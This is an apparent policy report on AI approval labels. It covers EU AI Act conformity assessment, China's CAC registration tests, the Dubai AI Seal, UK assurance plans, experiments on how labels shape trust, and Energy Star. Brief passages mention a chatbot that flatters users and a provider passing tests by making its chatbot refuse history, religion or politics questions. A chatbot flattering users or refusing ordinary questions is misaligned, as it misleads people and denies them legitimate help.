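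Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and many can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Union amendments state that such codes have limited legal effect and that following one gives no presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet asked for harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. A developer that signs the code is therefore promising to work in a certain way, and a buyer would be wrong to treat its signature as a certificate.

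If a hospital adapts a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, the hospital becomes responsible for the assessment. The original supplier must then provide documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that overlooked such a clause would have to assess the system without seeing its inner workings.

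### When an update needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the present customer will use the changed version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified in advance in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

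Suppose the supplier of a recruitment tool replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The tool's purpose is the same, so it needs a new assessment only if the change affects compliance, which the supplier can hardly know without testing. A supplier that assesses its own tool also makes the first judgement about whether the change is substantial, and deciding that it is creates more work for the supplier. A self-assessment has no fixed expiry date, whereas a certificate from a notified body expires after no more than four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products.

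### What a CE mark meant on a breast implant

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark and certificates from a notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British expert review found in 2012 that the gel was not toxic but that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

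TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's quality system and the implant's design file. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold, which its purchase records might have revealed.

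The European court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, but the European ruling is the better guide to what the mark meant. The mark certified procedures that would have produced the approved implant if PIP had followed them, but a surgeon could easily have thought it certified the gel in the implants supplied.

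The US Food and Drug Administration had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline implants, a different product from the same plant.

EU law on medical devices has since become stricter, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples. Under the AI Act, they carry out periodic audits and may run further tests, but only for systems that need a notified body. A recruitment tool assessed by its own maker gets less outside scrutiny before sale than PIP's implants did, though regulators can investigate it afterwards.

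PIP's trick would be easier with AI, because a developer could show an examiner one model and serve customers another without having to hide any physical materials. But a company that buys an AI system can run its own test questions every week, while a surgeon could not analyse the gel in every implant. The company would lose that advantage if it stopped testing because the system had a CE mark.

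### China's registration

China's procedure involves more testing of what a model produces. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) have required companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers public chatbots. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Systems that a company develops for its own use are exempt, so a business can legally run an unregistered model.

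The provider tests its service or hires another firm to do so, and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials also put questions to the model themselves before the CAC approves the registration. The tests come from a technical document of 2024, *TC260-003*, which became the basis for the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimums:

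| Test | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People check training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test is useful to a buyer because, without it, a provider could pass the others by making its chatbot refuse any question about history, religion or politics.

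The samples are large enough to be fairly precise. If a service gives unacceptable answers to 12% of the questions in the provider's bank, it has about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% mark on 1,000 of them. But a provider that tests itself could draw a new sample whenever it failed, and in ten attempts the same service would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once. The provider also compiles the question bank and could train the model on it. The officials' own questions are therefore probably the better check, but a buyer cannot see them or how the model did.

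Acceptability depends mostly on content. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers breaches of "core socialist values", from inciting people to overthrow the state to spreading violence and obscenity. Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, and violations of people's rights, including privacy. Only two of the 31 concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers, and the document ties these to sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

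The question bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 20 on each of those two risks. If a provider included only that minimum, 40 of the 2,000 questions, or 2%, would test accuracy, and the service could get all 40 wrong and still score 98%. The document includes an instruction to reduce errors but sets no separate pass rate for accuracy. A registration number is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot is legal and that its answers stay within official limits, but very weak evidence that it can summarise a contract correctly.

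The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November 2025. It separately counts apps that only connect to a registered model, which go through a lighter procedure. The rise might reflect a growing industry, an easier examination or both. The CAC publishes the services that succeed but not the number that applied, so buyers can't work out the pass rate.

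An application must show the name and registration number of the model it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. A buyer may learn more about quality from the name than from the number. If he is considering a legal-advice app from an unfamiliar company, he can find out whose model it uses and look up independent tests.

However, those tests may concern a different version. *TC260-003* requires a provider to carry out a new security assessment after an important update, but the provider largely decides which updates are important. A faster or cheaper version that makes more factual errors could still pass a test that mostly checks for prohibited content.

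Buyers have an incentive to read more into the number than this, and sellers to let them. When the CAC began registering blockchain services in 2019, it warned that registration was not an endorsement of the company, its products or its services, and that nobody could use it for commercial purposes. The duty to display the AI registration makes it harder to keep registration separate from endorsement, because every user now sees an official number beside the product.

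### The Dubai AI Seal

Dubai's mark, the Seal, is explicitly meant to help buyers. *United Arab Emirates*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the aim as giving government and commercial customers a network of companies whose AI is "reliable, secure, and trustworthy". The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence issues the Seal to companies, which may display it in their marketing. The Seal carries a serial number that buyers can check on the scheme's website. Companies will also need it to work on government projects.

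Successful applicants receive one of six tiers, which from lowest to highest are E, D, C, B, A and S. The tier reflects the company's impact on Dubai's economy, though a buyer who sees an S would naturally assume that the product had done well in a safety test.

The application asks what AI work the company does, such as developing machine-learning libraries for other programmers, selling software as an AI product, or using AI within a product sold as something else. These questions help to separate companies that build AI from those that only advertise it, which is of some use to a procurement officer facing many unfamiliar suppliers. But the applicant supplies the information, and Baker McKenzie mentions no test of a product's accuracy, security or behaviour among the criteria.

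Suppose a large company employs many people in Dubai and sells a chatbot that often invents facts, while a small one sells a reliable chatbot. The large company should get the higher tier if the companies are judged on economic impact. The tier would indicate product quality only if companies with more economic impact also tended to make better products. They might, since they can afford more testing and have more to lose from a scandal, but a buyer could guess this from the company's size without a seal.

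Since the Seal applies to the company, a new version of the product has no obvious effect on it. A supplier could replace its model and keep the same tier. A customer who believed the government had tested the product would be misled as badly as by an outdated approval, even though no version was ever approved.

Applying is free, so the centre does not depend on fees as a commercial certifier does. But it still has an interest in approving companies, because the Seal is part of a government plan to speed up AI adoption and the programme will look more successful if many companies hold one.

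### Britain starts with the examiners

Britain has no approval mark for AI products. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, covers the people and firms that would examine AI systems, but not the certification of AI products. "Assurance" means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The department counted 524 AI assurance companies in the British market and found the quality of their services unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

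The department weighed three ways to improve assurance:

- Professional certification or registration would show that an individual assessor has the right skills.
- Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a bias audit.
- Accreditation would confirm that a firm is competent and impartial.

It chose to begin with professionals, but judged that setting up a regulated professional body and standard immediately "may be premature" because the market was young and the necessary skills and training were not yet in place.

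It thought the market was not mature enough for the other two. Many of the standards for assurance methods were new, and few firms had adopted them. Certifying a method too early might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not, and could make it harder to change as practice improved. Certification could also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Standards for accreditation were also scarce, and assurance firms offer such varied services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write.

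The reasoning seems sound, and the point about false consensus applies equally to marks for products. But starting with individuals gives buyers little help for some years, and examiners need more than skill. PIP deceived an experienced certifier that had announced its visits and never looked at the purchase records. The roadmap covers part of this problem. It notes that firms under audit may refuse to share information, and it promised work on what access assessors should have.

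The first step, the promised consortium, launched in June 2026, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, a technology trade association that is taking part. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium. Its tasks for the first year are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different roles require, and map the information that assessors need from their clients. A professional certificate is meant to follow, probably for AI auditors first.

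Andy Burnham's government has since replaced Keir Starmer's, which published the roadmap. The new government does not appear to have abandoned the plan, but its announcements have concentrated on security. In September it named a new vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October it promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The security measures in that package include nothing specifically for the assurance profession.

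Other organisations are moving faster than planned in the roadmap. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate would cover how a company runs its AI work, much as PIP's certificate covered its quality system. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched assurance schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management, as Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

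In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. They expect the certificate to serve as a mark of quality that would also help the firms win private customers. The institute would need a wider mandate from ministers to do this work.

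A certified assessor would still need access to the models. The institute itself has no legal power to demand access and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and British testers lost access for 17 days.

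## How people react to approval labels on AI

A label can affect what people say about an AI system, which system they choose, and how good the resulting decisions are. These effects can occur separately. Someone might rate a certified chatbot as more trustworthy but use it no more than before, or use it more but make worse decisions. Most experiments on AI labels measure only stated trust, usually in hypothetical systems.

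### A market with bad systems in it

The simulated market in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real choices. Its 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. In every round, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems and accept its answer. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and a wrong one earned nothing. Participants then learned whether the answer was right, and the next round offered a new pool of ten systems.

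Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. At those rates, a round was worth an average of 27 coins with a good system, 4.5 with a bad one and 16.5 without AI.

In six groups of 50 people each, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score of roughly 65% or 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A seventh group of 30 people had nine bad systems among their ten and saw a second rating, for data quality, which identified every bad one.

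The value of delegating one decision follows from these numbers:

| Bad systems out of ten | Random pick is good | Coins expected | High-scoring pick is good | Coins expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 20.3 | 88% | 24.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 13.5 | 67% | 19.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 6.8 | 25% | 10.1 |

In this way, one imperfect score could offset a doubling of bad systems. If six systems are bad, avoiding those with low scores rules out four of them, and a random pick from the rest is good 67% of the time. That is almost as good as picking at random without scores when only three systems are bad.

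Participants used the scores to choose better systems. Over ten decisions, those who saw scores earned 36 more coins than those who did not when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. That is about one extra correct answer in ten. With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins, which could easily have been chance. In that market, even a high-scoring system was probably bad, so participants would have done best to decide for themselves.

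Across the groups with and without scores, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and still 33% when nine were. The scores made no significant difference to these rates. This is mildly reassuring about complacency, since favourable scores did not lead people to delegate more, but the scores also did not help people see when to avoid delegating altogether.

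The fully informed group, by contrast, delegated too little. They could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Compared with delegating everything, this cost them an average of 147 coins, or nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own judgement, like to stay in control, or distrust AI even when they know its quality, but they did not test these explanations. The effort of finding the one good system in ten may also have discouraged delegation, since ratings appeared only when a participant moved the cursor over a system, and the order changed every round.

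The experiment is better evidence about disclosure than about approval marks, because the score had no issuer and no threshold. The bad systems were also unusually bad, since being right 15% of the time in a choice between two answers is worse than chance. Participants could not check an answer before accepting it, so the experiment cannot show whether a good score makes people check less.

### What people say about labelled systems

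*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reported the first experiment on such labels. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others chosen to match the Swiss census. A label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three similar studies. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. Some saw a label certifying it as trustworthy AI. The second study added a fuller label that listed seven principles, including human oversight and privacy. The third study used only the fuller label, and half its participants considered music recommendations instead of a job application. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

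| Participants | Label | Change in trust in the system's competence | Change in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 | With principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | With principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The study in the last row is probably the best guide because it had the largest and most representative sample. In that study, the fuller label raised people's intention to use the system only about a quarter as much as in the second study.

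Even that may overstate a label's effect in a shop or a procurement office. Participants in the third study read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. People with no other information would be unlikely to ignore this. Real buyers also see a price, a brand and a sales pitch, and few read an explanation of the label first.

The label worked equally well for low-stakes and high-stakes systems, contrary to what Scharowski et al. found. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use the label as a shortcut and assume the certifier has already allowed for the risks. If so, they may not ask for stronger evidence about a system that screens job applicants than about one that picks songs, even though a screening mistake would harm them far more.

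Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a low, middle or high grade for data security and privacy. As the grade improved, people trusted the products more, felt less anxious and were willing to pay more. Written labels produced more trust than traffic-light graphics, but people were willing to pay more for products with the graphics. A certifier who wants buyers to understand a label might therefore prefer a different design from a seller who wants to charge more.

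*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 people, using an overall trustworthiness grade and more realistic advertisements. Higher grades again raised trust, and this time they also raised people's intention to use the product. They did not change what people thought of the brand.

### Labels that made no difference

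*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which seals generally left trust in AI systems unchanged, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants said they most wanted seals for verification, the kind they understood least.

Verification here means formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input. An ordinary test covers only the cases someone tried. For example, a proof might show that an automated financial adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

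*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) compared such a proof with a certificate. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank's adviser. One group read about an AI adviser with no quality check. Another read that TÜV, an inspection organisation Germans know from car safety tests, had certified the AI. A third read that the AI's developers had formally verified it. The fourth read about a certified human adviser.

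| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unchecked | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI groups. The verified AI had the lowest trust score and the highest median investment of the AI advisers, but these differences are not good evidence that people acted on the proof without admitting to more trust. People who said they trusted their adviser more also tended to invest more.

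Certificates could have a moderate effect on investment that the study did not detect. The certified AI received about €2,800 more on average than the unchecked one, but answers varied so widely that the margin of error on this difference is roughly €7,600 in either direction. Participants might also have behaved differently if they had risked their own money.

People with the verified adviser did feel that they had a clearer idea of how it worked than people with the unchecked one (3.30 against 2.95 on a five-point scale). They had learned that a proof existed, but the description did little to explain how the adviser chose investments. That feeling could contribute to complacency, because a buyer who thinks he understands a product has less reason to examine it.

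### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is the wording. TÜV's certificate came with a warning that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, while De Almeida and colleagues described expert approval without a warning. Both descriptions are realistic, since official schemes often carry disclaimers and advertisements tend to leave them out. A government mark might therefore have a large effect on buyers who see it only in an advertisement but little effect on those who read its terms.

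Reactions also depend on who issues the label. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, examined certificates for AI that conducts job interviews. How fair people found the procedure depended heavily on how much they trusted the label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), participants had mixed reactions to developers certifying themselves, and one wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

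How informative a government mark is depends largely on the quality of the examination behind it, but people's response seems to depend at least partly on what they already think of the issuer. Citizens who distrust their government may ignore an accurate mark, and others may rely on a mark from a careless examination because they trust the government that issued it. Printing an error rate beside the mark could help, but none of these label experiments tested whether people would use it.

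People's existing beliefs about the product may also explain some of the differences. Tausch and colleagues cite a theory that labels raise trust only up to a certain point. Trust in an adviser from an established bank might already be past that point, while trust in an unknown company's hiring software might not be.

People's stated trust in an AI model is a poor guide to how they will act. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with warnings rather than approval marks. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that was inclined to flatter them. Explicit warnings about flattery made them rate it as slightly less trustworthy and objective, and less worth returning to, but had only a limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. Approval marks might similarly raise trust without changing what people do.

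### What happens to systems without a label

Labelling one AI system can make people think less of an unlabelled one. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues asked participants to rate two systems, for example one for job applications and one for university admissions. Participants who saw a label on one system rated the other 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no labels. Their intention to use the unlabelled system was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32.

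These drops are modest, about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the wording may have enlarged them. Participants read that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label". In a shop, nobody points out the missing label, and many buyers would not notice.

Participants in both of Pfeuffer's experiments rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middle grade, which seems to conflict with de Almeida's results. In the 2025 experiment, however, they gave these ratings before they had heard of the labels, whereas de Almeida's participants knew that a certificate existed and that the system lacked it. Pfeuffer's participants might well have rated unlabelled products lower if she had asked them again after introducing the grades.

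Pfeuffer regards the middle rating as an unjustified bias, but it could also be a sensible guess. Average trust in the unlabelled products in 2025 was about 10 on a scale of 0 to 20, which is where we might expect a person with no information to put it. The products were imaginary, so they had no true quality that could show the guess was too high or too low.

Whether an unlabelled system deserves a lower rating depends on why it has no label. If every developer applies for the mark, as in the earlier example, only 25% of unmarked models are good, and buyers are right to avoid them. If most developers of good models don't apply, 72% of unmarked models are good, and avoiding them leads buyers to worse products. It would also hurt small developers that cannot afford certification.

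With a pass-or-fail label, buyers cannot tell a product that failed from one that nobody has examined. Pfeuffer argues that grades would reduce this ambiguity, because even a low grade shows that someone examined the product. But this works only if firms must display low grades. Otherwise they can leave them off, and buyers still cannot tell a product with a low grade from an unexamined one.

### Do people check less?

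Very few researchers have measured complacency directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with wrong answers from AI. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies it classifies measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

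If a certified system really is better, people are right to follow its advice more often. To find complacency, a researcher therefore has to observe whether people stop making checks that would still have been worth the effort.

The closest test so far is an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The AI consultancy OwnYourAI describes the results in *Certified But Imperfect*, its summary of the research paper of the same name. Some participants used a certified system and others an uncertified one. Either kind could be reliable or unreliable, so the certificate was sometimes misleading, as a real one would be.

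Before use, participants given a certified system reported more trust than those given an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and about 5% less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). After use, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either, and the system's performance mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

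Experience with the system seems to have quickly corrected participants' first impressions. That is encouraging for products whose mistakes soon become visible, but less so for AI that screens job applicants, because the company using it may never learn which good candidates it rejected. Such a company could keep the higher trust and lower vigilance that participants had before they used the system.

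Ratings of vigilance do not translate directly into errors caught, but the first section's example can show roughly how much harm a 5% drop might do. Suppose that the buyer's own tests became 5% less effective and caught 76% of bad models, down from 80%. With the original certifier, 3.3% of the marked models he adopted would be bad, still far below the 7.9% he would get from full testing without a mark. With the lenient certifier, who passes 80% of bad models, the figure would be 8.4%, so the drop in vigilance would more than cancel the mark's small benefit.

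The experiment also had a result that favours certificates, because participants with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. A system that is often wrong can still be right about a case that the user has misjudged, and the certificate seems to have stopped people from dismissing it altogether. But this measure counts only correct advice, so it does not show whether certification also made people complacent about accepting wrong advice.

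Research reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues suggests how a certifier might keep buyers alert. In one experiment, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. But descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Source citations, which make an answer easier to check, also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

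None of this research concerned approval marks, but it suggests that a mark with a short list of known weaknesses would be safer than one with a general disclaimer. For instance, a certificate for a legal research tool could state that the tool often misses recent judgments. A law firm would then know what to check, but the developer might not want to display the certificate.

### Buyers for companies and governments

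The label experiments mostly put participants in the position of consumers, job applicants or individual users. None asked them to buy AI for a public agency or a company, even though organisations are the main audience for some of the marks already in use, such as the Dubai Seal.

Professional buyers might rely less on an approval mark, since they have more expertise and can run their own tests. However, Erlei and colleagues cite research in which radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its signal was certain but failed to adjust their judgement properly when it was uncertain. A pass-or-fail mark could make such adjustments harder, because it doesn't show how close the product came to failing. Professional investors also relied heavily on credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

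Officials also have different incentives from the participants in an experiment. Participants in the simulated market lost coins if they chose a bad system. An official whose certified system fails can point to the certificate in his defence, as Tillipman argued about federal tests. He may therefore have a reason to prefer the certified product even if he doubts that the certificate means much, and measuring his trust in the label would miss this.

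People who know AI well seem to want more from a certificate. OwnYourAI summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users viewed certification more favourably. The lay users tended to favour annual checks, while the experts wanted monitoring tied to updates. Monitoring tied to updates better addresses the problem of approvals going out of date, because a developer can change a model several times a year.

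The experts also proposed that certifiers of medical AI assess the doctor and the system together. Such an assessment could reveal complacency if it compared the results of doctors who knew the system was certified with those of doctors who did not. Researchers could study procurement the same way by giving purchasing staff an AI system with a fault that their usual tests would find, telling half of them that the government had approved it, and counting how many in each group still ran the tests.

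## Energy Star: a government label that changed what people bought

Experiments on AI labels mostly use imaginary products, but economists have studied an older government label in real shops. Energy Star, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created in 1992, marks products that are more efficient than the law requires. NTIA cited it as a precedent for certifying AI. NTIA reports that about 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers take part, and it quotes the programme's estimate that certified products save a typical household about $450 a year on energy bills.

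### How the label works

The label is a pass-or-fail logo with no numbers on it. For large appliances, the EPA sets the threshold as a percentage below the most electricity a model may legally use under the federal minimum standard. According to the economist Sébastien Houde's *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), a refrigerator had to use 10% less than the legal maximum to earn the label before 2004, 15% less from 2004 to 2008, and 20% less from April 2008 until 2014.

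The EPA considers raising a threshold when certified products have become common or better technology is available. It usually gives a year's notice, and then products that miss the new threshold lose the label. This keeps the label from spreading to nearly every product. eBay has also raised the threshold for its seller badge.

The legal maximum for a refrigerator's electricity use depends on its size, its door design and whether it makes ice. A large certified refrigerator can therefore use more electricity than a small uncertified one. A buyer who wants a low bill would do better to read EnergyGuide, a yellow label that every model must carry. It shows the yearly electricity use and the estimated running cost at the national average electricity price.

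### Refrigerators that lost the label

Certified refrigerators also differ from uncertified ones in size, features and energy use, so comparing their sales would not isolate the label's effect. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, instead studied refrigerators that lost the label while still on sale. He used sales records from 2008 to 2011 from a large US retailer with stores in every state, and analyzed about 137,000 purchases by homeowners, who were likely to pay their own electricity bills.

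When the threshold rose in April 2008, 674 of the 1,483 models that the retailer sold that year lost the label. The machines were the same as before, so a change in their sales relative to other models, after allowing for price, would reflect the label. Some store managers may have removed the labels late, which weakens the comparison. In a smaller case that avoided this problem, the EPA withdrew the label from 21 models at short notice in January 2010 because faulty tests had understated their electricity use. Manufacturers had no time to prepare, but buyers also saw corrected energy figures.

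Houde used differences in electricity prices, which in 2008 ranged from 3 to 42 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) across the country, to find out which buyers cared about energy use itself. An efficient refrigerator saves more money where electricity is expensive, so buyers who consider running costs should be willing to pay more for one there. Buyers who go by the label should treat all certified models as equally efficient. Those who ignore energy should respond only to price and other features.

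On average, buyers would pay $30 to $57 extra for the label, depending on their income. But most of that came from a minority who valued it very highly:

| Household income | Consider energy costs | Rely on the label | Ignore both | Extra that label users would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

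The amounts in the last column are in addition to the energy savings that buyers could expect from a certified model, which were fairly small. A refrigerator that used 500 kWh a year, exactly 20% below the legal maximum, saved 125 kWh a year compared with a similar model at the maximum. At the average price of 11.3 cents per kWh, that is about $14 a year, or roughly $250 over the 18-year life that Houde assumes. Label users in the two richer groups would have paid over $420 more than the savings justified.

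Houde suggests that some buyers may have enjoyed doing something for the environment, while others may have taken the label as a sign of general quality. The second idea has some basis, since a quarter of the models that met the 2008 threshold had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9% of uncertified models. But buyers can see the finish without the label, and Houde's estimates hold a model's features constant.

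The study is also relevant to complacency, because some buyers seem to have used the Energy Star logo instead of the yellow label, which gave more precise information. When Houde simulated a market without Energy Star, more buyers worked out their energy costs, and the average buyer was better off by $5 to $12, depending on income.

This is weaker evidence than the sales data. No shop in the study removed the label from every refrigerator, so Houde could only predict the increase in careful buyers from a model. The simulation also leaves out environmental benefits and treats the extra value buyers place on the label as a mistake. If that value reflects real satisfaction, removing the label might leave buyers worse off.

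Still, the label gave shoppers little information by then. In 2010 the average certified refrigerator in the data used 501 kWh a year and the average uncertified one used 525, a difference of less than $3 a year in electricity. Certified models tended to be larger, and manufacturers had adapted their products to the threshold.

### Why products gather at the threshold

In a 2022 study, Houde compared the energy use of refrigerators on the US market between 2003 and 2011. Most models either just met the legal minimum standard or just met the Energy Star threshold. Few did better than the threshold unless the EPA had announced a higher one. Manufacturers tended to sell both kinds, so the pattern did not come from firms specialising in one or the other.

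Any pass-or-fail mark creates a reason to do this. Suppose that each 1% cut in electricity use adds $2 to the cost of making a refrigerator, and that buyers will pay $50 more for the label but nothing for efficiency itself. The threshold is 20%:

| Cut in electricity use | Added cost | Added price | Gain to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 19% | $38 | $0 | −$38 |
| 20% | $40 | $50 | $10 |
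| 25% | $50 | $50 | $0 |

The manufacturer does best at exactly 20%. If its buyers valued the label at less than $40, it would do best at 0%. A firm that sells to both kinds of buyer will offer some models at 0%, some at 20% and none in between. It would go beyond 20% only if enough buyers would pay at least $2 for each further 1%, as some of those who consider energy costs might.

Buyers lose some choice. Someone who would gladly pay for a refrigerator that uses 30% less energy may not find one in the shop. Houde warns in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a simple mark can crowd out high quality in this way. Products at the threshold also have no margin for error. If a test overstates energy savings by two percentage points, a refrigerator listed at 20% does not deserve its label, while one listed at 25% still does. Similarly, an AI model that barely passed its test could easily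 fall below the threshold after an update.

The label also benefits buyers by giving manufacturers a reason to improve models that would otherwise only meet the legal minimum. When the EPA announced the 2008 threshold, manufacturers introduced models that met it within the same year, and they later dropped models that had lost the label. The label may save more energy by changing what manufacturers make than by informing shoppers. Houde's simulation leaves out this benefit because it keeps products and prices fixed.

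Houde estimated that sellers charge 1% to 6% more for refrigerators with the label. He based this on the 2008 and 2010 withdrawals and on pairs of refrigerators that were nearly identical except in energy use. On a $1,300 refrigerator, the premium is $13 to $78, close to what the average buyer would pay for the label. He found similar premiums on dishwashers, clothes washers and air conditioners.

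### The gas-powered alarm clock

Until 2010 manufacturers certified most products themselves by sending the programme a list of models that met the threshold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this system with fictitious products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before any of their products were certified.

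The fake companies then submitted 20 products with invented energy data. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. Another approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". An automated system had handled the application, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description. The website picture of an approved air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies found the products on the Energy Star website and contacted the fake companies to buy them.

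Officials did question a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any similar product on their list, but they approved it after the fake company confirmed the figure by email.

Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification, and this requirement did not help unless someone confirmed that the test had taken place. The programme rejected a light bulb and a ventilating fan because they lacked the required certification, but it approved the air cleaner after accepting the company's word that it met an outside laboratory's safety standard. It had not decided on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

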